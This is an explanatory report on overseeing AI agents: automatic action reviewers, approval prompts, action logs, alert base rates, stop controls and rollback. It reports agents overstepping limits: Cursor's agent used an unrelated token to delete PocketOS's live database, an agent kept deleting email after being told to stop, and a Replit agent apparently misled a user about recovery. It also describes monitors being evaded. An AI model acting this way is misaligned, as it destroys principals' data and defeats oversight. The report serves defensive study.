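In spring 2026, a Claude model reviewed Claude's actions and a GPT model reviewed Codex's. A reviewer trained by the same company on similar data may share the agent's mistaken beliefs, for example about which commands are safe. Withholding the agent's explanations from the reviewer stops the agent from persuading it, but can't correct a misunderstanding that both models have. None of the published tests measures how often the agent and reviewer fail together, so the size of this risk is unknown.

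The provider also has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. Anthropic promotes auto mode partly by saying that business customers who use it produce about 25% more code changes. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a post on Anthropic's blog, reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions. This commercial interest doesn't make the safety figures wrong, but the company that benefits from automatic review also designed most of the tests, chose what to publish and set the default.

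In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for individual and team subscribers, and in October it announced the same for most Claude apps. The supporting data covers only Claude Code. A reviewer that detects dangerous shell commands may be worse at detecting a tactless email or an unfavourable contract. OpenAI has been more cautious with its desktop app. Users have to enable Auto-review in the settings before they can choose it, according to *权限*, the Chinese edition of OpenAI's permissions page.

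A provider has good reasons to build the reviewer, because it has the incident records, knows how the agent tends to behave and can update the agent and the reviewer together. OpenAI publishes Auto-review's code and default policy, so outsiders can inspect them, and lets companies replace part of the policy. A deployer can also add a check that doesn't depend on the provider. For example, the payroll company Gusto routes its connectors through its own gateway, which restricts what the agent can do before auto mode reviews the action.

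### Approving each action or intervening

Automatic review raises the question of whether people should approve individual actions or let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users have moved towards the second approach. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that the share exceeded 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% of the agent's turns to about 9%.

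Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users are still supervising, but in a different way. That is plausible, but interruptions are a weak measure of safety. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). The data also predates auto mode and comes almost entirely from programming, where someone can usually inspect the work before it affects anyone else.

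A person can intervene only if they are watching and the action is slow enough to stop. A scheduled task may run while the bakery's owner is asleep, and she can't stop an email that has already been sent. Yan describes a safety researcher who told her agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. Her instruction to confirm was only text given to the model, but an approval step enforced by the platform would have held the first deletion.

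Approving each action makes most sense for people who read every request. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for them. But the testers' results suggest that few people keep reading every request through a long session, and an owner who approves everything by reflex still delays the agent but gets little protection.

A compromise is to ask users for approval less often and at better moments. The high rejection rate for plans supports this, although some users surely reject plans as a matter of taste. Zhou and colleagues, as summarised by Salerno and colleagues, found that 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming once at the end, when an early mistake might already have spoiled the later steps.

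### Which actions to leave to a person

Anthropic's own model classified only 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls by agents as irreversible. At that rate, requiring approval only for irreversible actions would produce about 80 prompts per 10,000 actions, compared with the 720 in OpenAI's snapshot. An office agent would probably trigger more than 80, because it sends more messages than a software agent, and nearly half of the calls Anthropic's model classified came from software work.

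Besides such actions, which depend on what the platform can undo, the evidence points to four kinds that a person should approve:

- **Spending money or accepting a contract.** In ChatGPT Wallet, the user reviews the merchant, items, total and card, then confirms with a fingerprint or face scan, according to OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of its release notes. Anthropic's browser extension doesn't allow purchases at all.
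- **Communicating with other people in the user's name.** At two of the three companies that Vorwerck describes, engineers who otherwise rely on auto mode keep such messages for themselves.
- **Changing systems that customers or colleagues depend on.** An engineer at Gusto checks every call by hand when the agent works on live infrastructure, and Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes of this kind.
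- **Granting access or weakening a safeguard.** An agent that can approve its own permissions makes all the other limits optional.

The companies' practices are weaker evidence than an experiment, and Anthropic selected the customers. But the practices are consistent with what the surveyed practitioners said they check most carefully, and with how the two reviewers tend to fail. A reviewer can recognise a payment or a deletion but has trouble knowing whether the owner agreed to that specific action.

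Users are better off refusing access in advance to sensitive data that the task doesn't need. In Yan's study, when participants' "ask" rules sent them requests to read private messages and bank transactions, they approved most of them. If the bakery's owner never wants the agent to open her bank statements, blocking access in the settings is safer than relying on herself to refuse when she is tired.

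## Monitoring and records of what the agent did

An automatic reviewer lets most actions through without a person looking at them. If one of those actions causes harm, the deployer has to notice the harm and find out how it happened. Both depend on an *action log*, a record of each action's time, authority, inputs and results. Monitoring means checking the agent's actions for problems while it works or soon afterwards.

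### What an action log must contain

Suppose a café that buys bread from the bakery writes in June to complain about its May bill, and the owner asks her agent to sort it out. The agent reads the café's email, opens the price list in the file drive and looks up the café in the customer database. It then raises the café's discount from 5% to 15% and sends an apology. In mid-July the owner notices that the café is paying too little. To find out why, she needs a log with eight kinds of entry:

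| Field | Entry for this task | What she can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The owner | On whose authority the agent acted |
| Agent instance | Run 4182, started at 09:14 on 3 June | Which of several agents or runs made the change |
| Instruction | "Check whether we overcharged the café in May and put it right" | Whether the agent went beyond its task |
| Data read | The café's email, January's price list, the café's customer record | Where the 15% could have come from |
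| Tool calls | Change the discount from 5% to 15%; email the café | What exactly changed |
| Approval | The automatic reviewer allowed the change; the owner allowed the email | Whether a person ever looked at the discount |
| Result | The database and the mail service accepted the calls | Whether the actions took effect |
| Later effects | Four invoices with the new discount | How much money is at stake |

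An *agent instance* is one running copy of an agent, with its own user and history.

A log that lists every action can still be of little use if it omits details. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an entry that records a database call but not the query or the data it returned. At the bakery, an entry that reads "customer record updated" would show that something changed on 3 June, but not what the change was.

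A log must also preserve the order of events, as *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) argues. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, runs into a policy check, rewrites the text and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the log contains only the final email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent fixed a real problem or found wording that got past the check.

Recording more events doesn't make up for a missing field. Suppose the bakery has a rule that a person must approve every change to a discount. If the log has no field for approvals, nobody can tell from it whether the agent broke the rule, however many entries it has. Nian and colleagues prove a general version of this. They admit the result is not deep, but it is a useful warning to anyone who chooses a log's format before knowing what questions will come up.

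The hardest fields to fill are the data the agent read and the later effects of its actions. Most logs list the agent's steps without showing which earlier step each one relied on. The agent had read both the café's email and the price list before it chose 15%, so the owner would have to compare the two documents to work out which one the figure came from. A system like CaMeL, which tags each value with its source, could record this. Another program produced the four invoices weeks after the run had ended, so she can trace them to the agent only if the database stored the run's number beside the new discount.

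Existing logs often lack even the fields that are easier to record. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study that ran agents' logs through software that checks rules about the order of events. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so the software could do little more than flag risky types of action. In a test on logs of failures in multi-agent systems, the best of the first three methods found the step that caused the failure in only 14.2% of cases. Newer methods may do better, but *From Agent Traces to Trust* found no benchmark that tests the complete chain from an agent's sources to its actions.

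### Why the log has to come from outside the agent

The platform's ordinary software is a better source for what an agent did than the agent itself. The software executes every tool call, so it can record the call and its result regardless of what the model writes. If the owner asks the agent what it did, the model produces the answer in the same way as any other text, so it may omit a step or describe one that never happened. An attacker who plants an instruction to forward old invoices can also plant one to leave the forwarding out of the agent's answer.

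The agent must also be unable to change the log later. A coding agent that has permission to tidy a folder could delete a log stored there, with no bad intent at all. Nian and colleagues rank the protection of a log in four levels:

- **None:** someone can alter an entry without leaving a trace.
- **Append-only:** the system accepts new entries but doesn't allow anyone to delete or reorder old ones.
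- **Hash-chained:** each entry includes a *hash*, a short code computed from the entry before it. Changing an old entry breaks the match with the next one.
- **Signed:** a digital signature lets an outsider verify the entries without relying on the system that produced them.

Someone who controls an entire hash-chained log could still change an entry and recompute every hash after it. Signing the log prevents outsiders from doing this, but not the company that holds the signing key. A deployer can protect itself by copying the log to its own storage soon after each event, so any later change would show up as a difference between the copies.

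Good protection against tampering is rare but seems to add little delay. Of the earlier approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed, only two made tampering detectable. They also report that Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed, hash-chained record, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond.

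### Proposals for identifiers, monitoring and logs

Researchers proposed most of these tools before agents were in wide use. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) described three measures. An *agent identifier* shows other parties that they are dealing with an agent, and may show which one. *Real-time monitoring* checks an agent's activity as it happens and doesn't require storing it. *Activity logs* keep selected inputs and outputs for later investigation. The paper set out options and their risks but did not recommend immediate adoption.

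Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) developed the first measure, identifiers, in *IDs for AI Systems*. They argued that an identifier should refer to a single instance of a system, because two copies can behave differently, for example if an attacker has hijacked one. They compared it to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up that plane's maintenance history. User accounts can't distinguish between two agents working for the same person, and access tokens usually identify only a user or device, and only at one service. An identifier could also link to the agent that created the instance, so an investigator could trace a sub-agent's actions back to their origin.

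*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) expanded the proposals into agent infrastructure, meaning shared systems outside the agents themselves. These included *identity binding*, which links an agent to a person or company that can answer for it, and a separate channel for agents' traffic, which a service could shut off in an emergency without locking out human users. The paper also proposed *oversight layers*, which detect when someone needs to step in and give that person a way to do so.

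Deployed products now have parts of this. The automatic reviewers in Claude Code and Codex are a form of real-time monitoring, and large customers can export activity logs. Identifiers are much less developed. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that at the end of 2025, only 7 of 30 leading agents published stable details that websites could use to recognise them. Six presented themselves as an ordinary browser. Only ChatGPT agent signed its web requests, which lets a website confirm that a request came from that product. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also judged agent infrastructure to be less mature for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour.

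### What developers disclose

The AI Agent Index is a public survey of what companies reveal about their agents. Its newest edition came out in February 2026 and covers 30 widely used products as they stood at the end of 2025. Ten showed users a detailed trace of the agent's actions and reasoning, and six showed only a summary of the reasoning. Twelve offered no usage monitoring or only notified users when they reached a limit. For many of the business products, it was unclear from public documents whether customers could monitor individual runs.

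Developers disclosed less about safety. The index has eight safety fields for each agent, or 240 in total, and Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of them. Twenty-five agents had no published internal safety results, and 23 had no information about third-party testing. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields.

These figures measure what companies publish, because Staufer and colleagues worked from public documents and didn't test the agents. They gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments for only four of the 30 agents. Some companies may therefore monitor their agents well without saying so. The index also predates the mergers and new logging products of 2026. A published description of a monitoring system doesn't prove that the system works. In 2026, outside testers found gaps in a leading AI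 laboratory's monitoring of its own agents.

### OpenAI's Compliance API

OpenAI's Compliance API lets an organisation export records of its members' ChatGPT use to its own storage and search tools. In December 2025, OpenAI made it part of a larger logging platform and added records of sign-ins, administrators' changes and Codex use, according to OpenAI's *New tools for ChatGPT Enterprise*. The platform provides the records as files that OpenAI describes as immutable.

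The records are fairly complete for workspace agents, the shared team agents that OpenAI introduced in April. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) lists the start and end of each run, the agent's messages, requests to connectors and their completion, the skills it used, and what it read, wrote or deleted in memory. OpenAI says that 99% of events appear in the log within 30 minutes. This is soon enough for an investigation but too late to stop an agent from leaking a file, which can take seconds.

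According to OpenAI's *Governance*, the export for Codex contains the prompts and responses as well as the user, time and model. OpenAI keeps these records for up to 30 days. A company that discovered a Codex mistake after about six weeks, as the bakery's owner did with the wrong discount, would need to have saved its own copy of the records.

Only eligible Enterprise and Edu customers can access the compliance logs, and their administrators need the right permissions, according to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*. A small firm on the Business plan can't use them. Employees of organisations with access may overestimate their privacy. Since October they have been able to lock a chat behind a PIN, but its messages still go into the compliance logs, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026).

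The exports leave out several kinds of activity:

- **Codex with an API key.** They cover people who sign in to Codex through ChatGPT, but not those who connect with a developer's key.
- **Details of local work.** The agent's decisions about tools on an employee's computer go through a separate export, which the company has to configure, according to Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Governance APIs*. That export omits the text of prompts unless the company switches it on.
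- **Some connected applications.** Coverage depends on the application, the product and the company's settings. OpenAI advises customers to confirm it for each application before relying on the logs.
- **What happens inside other services.** A record can include the request to an application and the response, but whatever the application does next appears only in its own records, if anywhere.

Atlas, the browser that OpenAI closed in August, produced no Compliance API logs, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas for Enterprise*.

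Anthropic has a similar service for its Enterprise customers. *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes a single record for each session, containing prompts, responses and tool activity. At launch, this beta version left out Claude Code on the web and sessions that ran through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services.

Companies have to turn on such records before they need them. Anthropic captures some of them only while its Compliance API is active, and Anthropic's *Visibility* warns that nobody can fill the gaps later. Researchers have tried to recover missing information from an agent's output. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical pattern in the text each agent writes. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82–87% of the text to the right agent. But the method can't show whether an agent followed a policy or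 had approval.

### Nine real alerts among a thousand

Even with a complete log, someone has to find the harmful actions in it. Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A detector catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

- true alerts: 0.90 × 10 = 9
- false alerts: 0.01 × 99,990 ≈ 1,000
- share of alerts that are true: 9 / 1,009 ≈ 0.9%

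More than 99% of the detector's alerts are false, even though it sounds accurate, because harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by about 10,000 to 1. It also misses one harmful action. If each alert takes two minutes to check, the day's alerts take nearly 34 hours, the full working day of more than four people. The reviewers would probably become careless, as the testers in Anthropic's study did after approving many harmless commands.

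A false-alarm rate of 1% is realistic. Aegis wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless tool calls, a rate that would produce about 1,200 false alerts a day here. That test used routine calls such as reading a file, so messier office work could produce more. Even at the 0.4% rate that Anthropic measured for auto mode, there would be about 400 false alerts a day. For half of the alerts to be true, the rate would have to fall to roughly 0.01%, or one harmless action in 10,000.

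A second check can remove most of the false alerts. If it keeps 90% of the true alerts and dismisses 99% of the false ones, about 8 true and 10 false alerts remain. This assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is doubtful if they are similar models.

The company could instead examine whole tasks. Suppose the 100,000 actions belong to 5,000 tasks of 20 actions each. A detector that evaluates each task as a whole and wrongly flags 1% of them would produce only about 50 false alerts. Flagging a task whenever any of its actions looks suspicious would achieve little. If the false alarms are independent, a harmless task has a 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18% chance of triggering at least one, which leaves about 900 tasks to check. The whole-task detector would need a log that connects all 20 actions, and it would have to classify a long, varied record as reliably as the first detector classified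 a single action.

### When almost anything is normal

A common kind of detector learns what a program usually does and flags anything else. This suits an agent with a narrow job. If the bakery had an agent that only checked invoices, any attempt to open the payroll would stand out. But an integrated agent might open the payroll every month, publish a web page every week and write to strangers every day, so each step of a payroll leak would look familiar.

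The detector could instead look for unusual combinations of steps, but it may then flag legitimate work, because an agent with many connectors can combine steps in many ways and most legitimate combinations are rare. For example, the first time the owner asks for a staff newsletter that includes birthdays from the payroll, the agent will read a sensitive file and then email some of its contents to a group of people. A leak could produce the same pattern. New connectors and features also keep changing what is usual, so a detector trained on last month's work may flag normal work this month.

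Comparing the agent's actions with its instruction works better in principle. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, gives the example of an agent permitted to draft replies to support tickets. To improve its replies, the agent retrieves customers' purchase histories, checks their billing and searches the complaint logs. Its credentials allow all of this, but nobody approved it as part of drafting a reply. ISACA therefore recommends monitoring the access an agent uses as well as the access it has. Someone still has to decide whether looking up a purchase history is overreach or good service, and managers might well disagree.

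Fixed rules avoid some of this difficulty. In 2024, Chan and colleagues expected real-time monitoring to work best for clear violations, such as using a forbidden tool or exceeding a spending cap. A rule that payroll data must never reach the website still applies however varied the agent's work becomes. As an agent takes on more jobs, its past behaviour becomes a weaker guide, so its deployer has to rely more on such rules.

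### Whether a single log makes monitoring easier

Merging applications should help monitoring by putting all of the agent's activity in one log. This argument is stronger for investigation than for detection. With five separate products, one log might record that someone read the payroll and another that someone published a page, and neither entry would look wrong. In a merged log, both entries have the same run number, so an investigator can connect them. ISACA suggests testing whether work can be traced by choosing a finished piece and trying to follow its last action back to the original request. A deployer is more likely to pass this test on one platform. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) adds that agents can keep detailed records automatically, which may make their work easier to follow than a person's.

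However, the log covers only the platform's side. When the bakery's agent sends an email with the owner's token, the mail service records the action under her account. If it works in a browser where she is signed in, the service may be unable to distinguish the agent's clicks from hers. Merging separate products into one agent can make this worse, because with a token for each product, the mail service could at least distinguish a scheduling tool from a writing tool.

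Shared accounts make it even harder to tell who is behind a request. Since September, teams in ChatGPT Enterprise have been able to run recurring tasks through one connected account, so members don't each have to connect their own. The outside service receives the requests from that account, and only the platform's log can show who set up the task.

An outsider harmed by an agent often needs the provider's help to identify who was using it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to do this without registering every agent in advance. Investigators place distinctive text where the agent will read it, and the provider searches its activity for that text to find the account. Simple versions of this text worked almost perfectly in tests where nobody tried to evade them, and the paper offers others designed to be harder for adversaries to evade. The method fails if the provider can't search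 the relevant activity or won't cooperate.

The provider also decides what the log contains, how long it is kept and which customers can have it, even though the provider's own agent or reviewer may have caused the problem under investigation. Exporting the log protects against later changes, but the export contains only what the provider recorded. A deployer can check part of the log, but only against records the provider doesn't control, such as those of a mail service. If the mail service shows 212 messages sent through the platform's token in a week and the platform's log shows 209, the log is missing three.

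A more complete log exposes more private information. A full record of the bakery's agent would contain much of the owner's mail, her staff's pay and her customers' details, along with everything she asked the agent to do. It would also include the café's complaint, although the café never agreed to that. Chan and colleagues warned in *Visibility into AI Agents* that as agents do more of people's work, information about agents becomes information about the people who use them. Governments or the companies that run the agents could use it for surveillance. A thief who broke into the log would also find material from every connected application in one place.

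Leaving content out of activity records reduces the privacy problem but doesn't remove it. Cowork can send activity records to a company's own monitoring system once an administrator sets this up. According to Anthropic's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, these records include users' email addresses and the paths of connected folders, regardless of the company's content settings. If a folder is named after an employee's grievance, its path alone can reveal sensitive information.

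Some products also record what people do, to give the agent context. In August, OpenAI added Computer History to its Mac app for Enterprise customers. According to Collab365's *OpenAI gives Enterprise admins control over ChatGPT screen context capture*, it records a person's activity in the applications and websites they choose. Both the administrator and the employee have to opt in, and the employee can view and delete the record. The feature wasn't available in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom or Switzerland at launch.

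Chan and colleagues suggest matching the level of detail to the risk of the activity, and giving most readers only totals or records without names. It is harder to decide how long to keep records, because people may not notice slow-moving harm until long after the agent has finished. The bakery's owner could keep the tool calls, approvals and results for a year but delete copies of the emails after a month. In July she would then know that the agent had changed the discount without a person's approval. To learn where the 15% came from, she would need the café's original message, so the log should at least record where to find it in her mailbox.

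## Stopping an agent and reversing its actions

When the bakery's owner discovered the wrong discount in July, she had to keep the agent from changing more discounts and correct the one it had already changed. Stopping an agent doesn't reverse what it has done, and there is little point in reversing its actions while it is still running, because it may repeat them. The platform executes the agent's calls, so stopping the agent depends mostly on the platform. Reversing its actions depends on what each connected application has saved and on who has seen or used the results since.

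### What a full stop must reach

Suppose the agent is emailing customers an outdated price list, and the owner presses a stop button that ends only the task on her screen. A lot may still be running:

| What has to stop | What happens if the stop misses it |
|---|---|
| The running task | The agent sends the next email |
| Sub-agents | A helper that received half of the customer list keeps working through it |
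| Schedules | The same job starts again on Monday morning |
| Event triggers | The next message from a customer starts a new run |
| Tokens | Any program that holds a copy can still act in the mail service |
| Work already handed over | The mail service sends the emails that the agent queued for later |

Tokens are easy to overlook because they can outlast the task. Some online services check only a token's signature and expiry time, so a token may keep working until it expires, even if the owner has cancelled it.

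Creating a new credential doesn't necessarily disable the old one either. Datta (2026) warned customers of the database company Prisma about this in *Railway's security incident*, after an October 2026 breach at Railway, a cloud hosting company. The intruder may have obtained customers' stored passwords and keys. Railway invalidated the API and project tokens that predated the breach.

Sub-agents have the same problem if they received their own credentials. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that revoking one credential should invalidate every credential derived from it. Otherwise someone may have to find and stop each sub-agent separately. The paper points to NVIDIA's OpenShell, which runs agents in sandboxes and issues new credentials whenever a sandbox restarts, so the old ones stop working. NVIDIA says that Sentry, its hardware design for monitoring agents from outside the machine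 they run on, can quarantine an agent within milliseconds.

A stop has to work without the model's cooperation. The safety researcher whose agent kept deleting her email had only her typed order to rely on. *The Law of Stop* (2026) concludes that a stop must rest on "controls that the agent cannot alter, disable, or circumvent". It also describes the opposite failure, in which an agent obeys a stop command without checking who issued it. If the bakery's agent obeyed a stop command in any email it read, anyone who could email it could halt the payroll run.

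Agents can also commit violations gradually, through a series of small steps that each look sensible. *The Law of Stop* cites a study in which a simple monitor flagged most violations three to four steps before they occurred. That is enough warning for an automatic stop, but probably too little for a person to intervene unless the steps are slow.

An agent on a single platform is easier to shut down completely, because the same company's software starts the tasks, keeps the schedules and holds the tokens. With five separate products, the owner would have to stop each one. But shutting down the whole agent would also stop the payroll run and the order confirmations, so the owner may hesitate to do it. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that shutting down an agent in a high-stakes setting can itself cause significant economic loss. Separate stops for one task, one connector and the whole agent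 would help.

### Pausing only the steps that depend on a held action

An approval prompt can pause one action without stopping an agent's other actions. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) tested common software frameworks for building agents. In every framework that had an approval step and could run actions in parallel, other actions went ahead while one waited for a decision. Some actions finished before a person could reject them, and others took effect after their deadline. In one design, resuming the task ran earlier actions again.

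Whether the other actions should wait depends on how they relate to the held one. Suppose the bakery's agent is waiting for the owner to approve an $80 refund to a café. It also plans to email the café that the money is on its way, and to total tomorrow's bread orders. The email has to wait, because it would be false if the owner refused the refund, but the agent can total the bread orders now because they don't depend on her decision.

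Freezing the whole agent until the owner decides would be safe but wasteful, especially if the owner is asleep. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes an alternative in which the held action waits under its own reference number while the agent does other work, and resumes when the decision arrives. To make this safe, the platform has to hold every step that would be wrong if the owner refused the refund, and every step that depends on those, directly or indirectly.

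Software can find some of these dependencies by tracking data, as CaMeL does. But it would miss that the café's email depends on the refund, because the email states that the refund happened without using any output from it. The plan therefore has to list such dependencies, and when nobody is sure whether a step depends on another, that step should wait.

The situation can also change while an action is on hold. In an example from *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), a person approves payment of an invoice, and the company then blocks the vendor. The paper's system, EffectMatch, ties each approval to the target, the amount and the state of the records at the time, and lets it be used only once. If the vendor's status changes, the old approval no longer authorises the payment.

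Selective pausing suits an agent that the owner still trusts. If she suspects that planted text has misled the agent, she can no longer rely on its plan to show which tasks depend on which, and she should stop everything.

### Rollback, compensating actions and sagas

*Rollback* restores the state that existed before an action. When that is impossible, a *compensating action* can offset the earlier action without erasing it. Suppose the agent concludes that the bakery overcharged the café, so it lowers a price in the price list, refunds $80 and emails an apology. The next day the owner finds that the old price was correct.

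| Step | How to reverse it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Edit the price list | Restore the earlier version (rollback) | Nothing, if nobody has used or edited the file since |
| 2. Refund $80 | Send an invoice for $80 (compensating action) | Two extra entries in the accounts, and a café that may refuse to pay |
| 3. Email the apology | Send a correction (compensating action) | The café has read the apology |

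In 1987, the database researchers Garcia-Molina and Salem described a way to organise such repairs, called a *saga*, in which each step is paired with another that offsets it. If the chain fails after step 3, the software offsets step 3 first, then step 2, then step 1. This order matters because later steps often rely on earlier ones. Here it also means that the café receives an explanation before an invoice.

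In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) apply this idea to agents whose users change their minds partway through a task. They sort actions into those that only read, those with an exact inverse, those that a further action can compensate for, and those that nothing can repair. If the agent has already taken an irreversible action that conflicts with the new instruction, it cannot fully satisfy that instruction, however well it plans. This follows from the definitions, but it gives workflow designers a practical reason to put irreversible steps as late as possible.

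Their method finds the earliest action that conflicts with the new instruction, reverses that action and every later step, then continues from there. If the owner decides that the café should get store credit instead of cash, the edit to the price list stays, and only the refund and the email need repair. In 1,008 test runs with the model DeepSeek-V3, this produced results about as good as starting again from scratch and wasted 14.6 times fewer steps. The tests used simulated tools whose reversibility was known. The method considers only the order of steps, so it also reverses later work unrelated to the conflict.

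*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes two research systems that arrange repairs differently. SagaLLM writes the compensating actions when it builds the workflow, while STRATUS keeps a stack of executed actions that a separate undo agent can reverse. Such features are still rare. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey by Ding and colleagues expose any form of rollback.

A compensating action also needs permission. An agent that can issue refunds but not invoices can't bill a customer for a refund it issued by mistake. This restriction is often reasonable, but someone else then has to know that correcting the mistake is their job.

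### Why long chains are hard to reverse

Even very reliable undo functions add up to an unreliable one over a long task. If each of n steps is reversible with probability p, and the steps are independent, the probability that all of them are reversible is pⁿ:

- 5 steps: 0.95⁵ ≈ 77%
- 20 steps: 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

In the longer chain of 20 steps, an average of one step can't be reversed. For a 95% chance of reversing all 20, each step would need about a 99.7% chance of being reversible.

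If each of twenty steps has a 95% chance of being reversible and the steps are independent, the chance of reversing the whole chain is about 36%. Real steps are seldom independent, and the chance could then be higher or lower. Twenty edits in one file store share the same version history, so they tend to be reversible together or not at all, and the chance for the whole chain could be as high as 95%. An integrated agent's chains are closer to the independent case because they run through several services, each with its own rules about what it keeps and for how long. They also tend to be longer, which further lowers the chance of reversing every step.

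Before an agent acts, POLAR, a system built by Kang and colleagues, checks whether the action can be reversed. Its developers write a table of which actions undo which others. When the agent proposes a change, the software searches the table for a sequence that would reverse it, scores each step from 0 to 1, and blocks the action if the lowest score is below 0.80. The scores describe how completely each step can be reversed and aren't probabilities, so a sequence of twenty steps at 0.95 scores 0.95 rather than the 0.36 that multiplying them would give. Using the lowest score reliably catches a single irreversible step but ignores the sequence's length.

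Kang and colleagues tried POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Average task scores improved in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. On airline tasks, the four weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points, but the two strongest scored lower, probably because a good agent has legitimate reasons to take actions that can't be undone. The scores measure whether agents completed their tasks, not how much harm the blocking prevented.

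### The deletion at PocketOS

PocketOS makes reservation software for car rental companies, and it kept its data on Railway. On Friday 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a *staging environment*, a copy of the system for testing. Jeremy Crane, the founder, published his account the next day under the title *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

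The agent encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume on Railway. It searched for a token, found one in a file unrelated to the job, and sent Railway a single request to delete the volume, which held the live database. According to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026), the deletion took about nine seconds.

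PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom web domains. In a passage quoted in The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, Crane wrote that nobody at PocketOS knew the token could also delete volumes, and that Railway had given no warning. Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by its employee Abdelwahab, confirms that the token had access to everything in the customer's account. Narrower tokens existed, but Abdelwahab concedes that the steps for creating a token didn't make it obvious which one to pick.

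A narrower token might not have helped. The Daily WTF tested Railway's token settings and found that even the narrowest kind allowed any operation within one environment. A token created for changing domains on the live system could still have been used to delete the live database.

The two sides also describe the backups differently. Crane wrote that Railway stored them in the same volume as the data, so both disappeared, and that the newest copy he could recover was three months old. Abdelwahab says that the agent used an old part of the programming interface that made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups off site. He doesn't say which copy Railway eventually used.

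Meanwhile, PocketOS worked from the three-month-old copy. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that Crane spent a day helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. By Sunday he had reached Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, and Railway restored the data within 30 minutes. Only Railway could reverse the deletion, and for two days PocketOS had no way of knowing that it could.

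Railway's dashboard already held deleted volumes for 48 hours so that users could change their minds, but its programming interface (API) deleted them immediately. The same deletion could therefore be harmless through the dashboard and disastrous through the API, and agents mostly use the API. Railway's *Changelog #0288* announced that API deletions now have the same 48-hour delay. Railway also began delaying deletion of the backups.

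This would have saved PocketOS, whose staff noticed the loss quickly. It wouldn't help with a mistake like the bakery's discount, which went unnoticed for six weeks, or with an agent that empties a database without deleting the volume. To restore the emptied database, a customer needs *point-in-time recovery*, which rebuilds a database as it was at a chosen moment. Railway's *Changelog #0306* (2026) describes a version that puts the recovered data in a separate database and leaves the current one unchanged, so the customer can copy back what is missing without losing newer entries.

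Crane also asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. The Daily WTF objects that such an answer isn't an explanation. An agent's statements about whether lost data can be recovered are no more reliable, so that question is better put to whoever runs the service. Fortune (2025) reported that an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a customer's database during a freeze on changes, and then appeared to mislead him about whether he could get the data back.

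### Five classes of reversibility

A platform could decide in advance how much freedom an agent gets with each action, based on how easily someone could reverse it. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose "Reversibility Classes" for this purpose:

| Class | Example at the bakery | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0: no effect | Read the ledger | Act |
| R1: restorable | Edit a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
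| R2: compensable | Place an order that the bakery can cancel for a known fee | Ask, or stay within a budget |
| R3: hard to recover | Change who has access to the file drive | Ask every time |
| R4: irreversible | Email the payroll to a stranger | Never without explicit authorisation |

An action counts as restorable only if someone has a full record of the earlier state, the principal can restore it without another person's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. The PocketOS deletion failed the second condition. An action that the software doesn't recognise goes into R4 by default.

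The classes don't always match other schemes. Zhai and colleagues treat a sent email as compensable because a correction can follow it. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended message to an outsider in R4 because the recipient can't unlearn what it contained. Which view fits depends on the email's content, since a correction can fix a wrong meeting time but not a leaked salary.

Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They put 333 tools in R0, the class for tools that change nothing, and 115 in R4, the least reversible class. More than half of the 203 tools that change anything are in R4. These are draft judgments about what the tools can do at their most powerful, and they don't measure how often agents use them that way.

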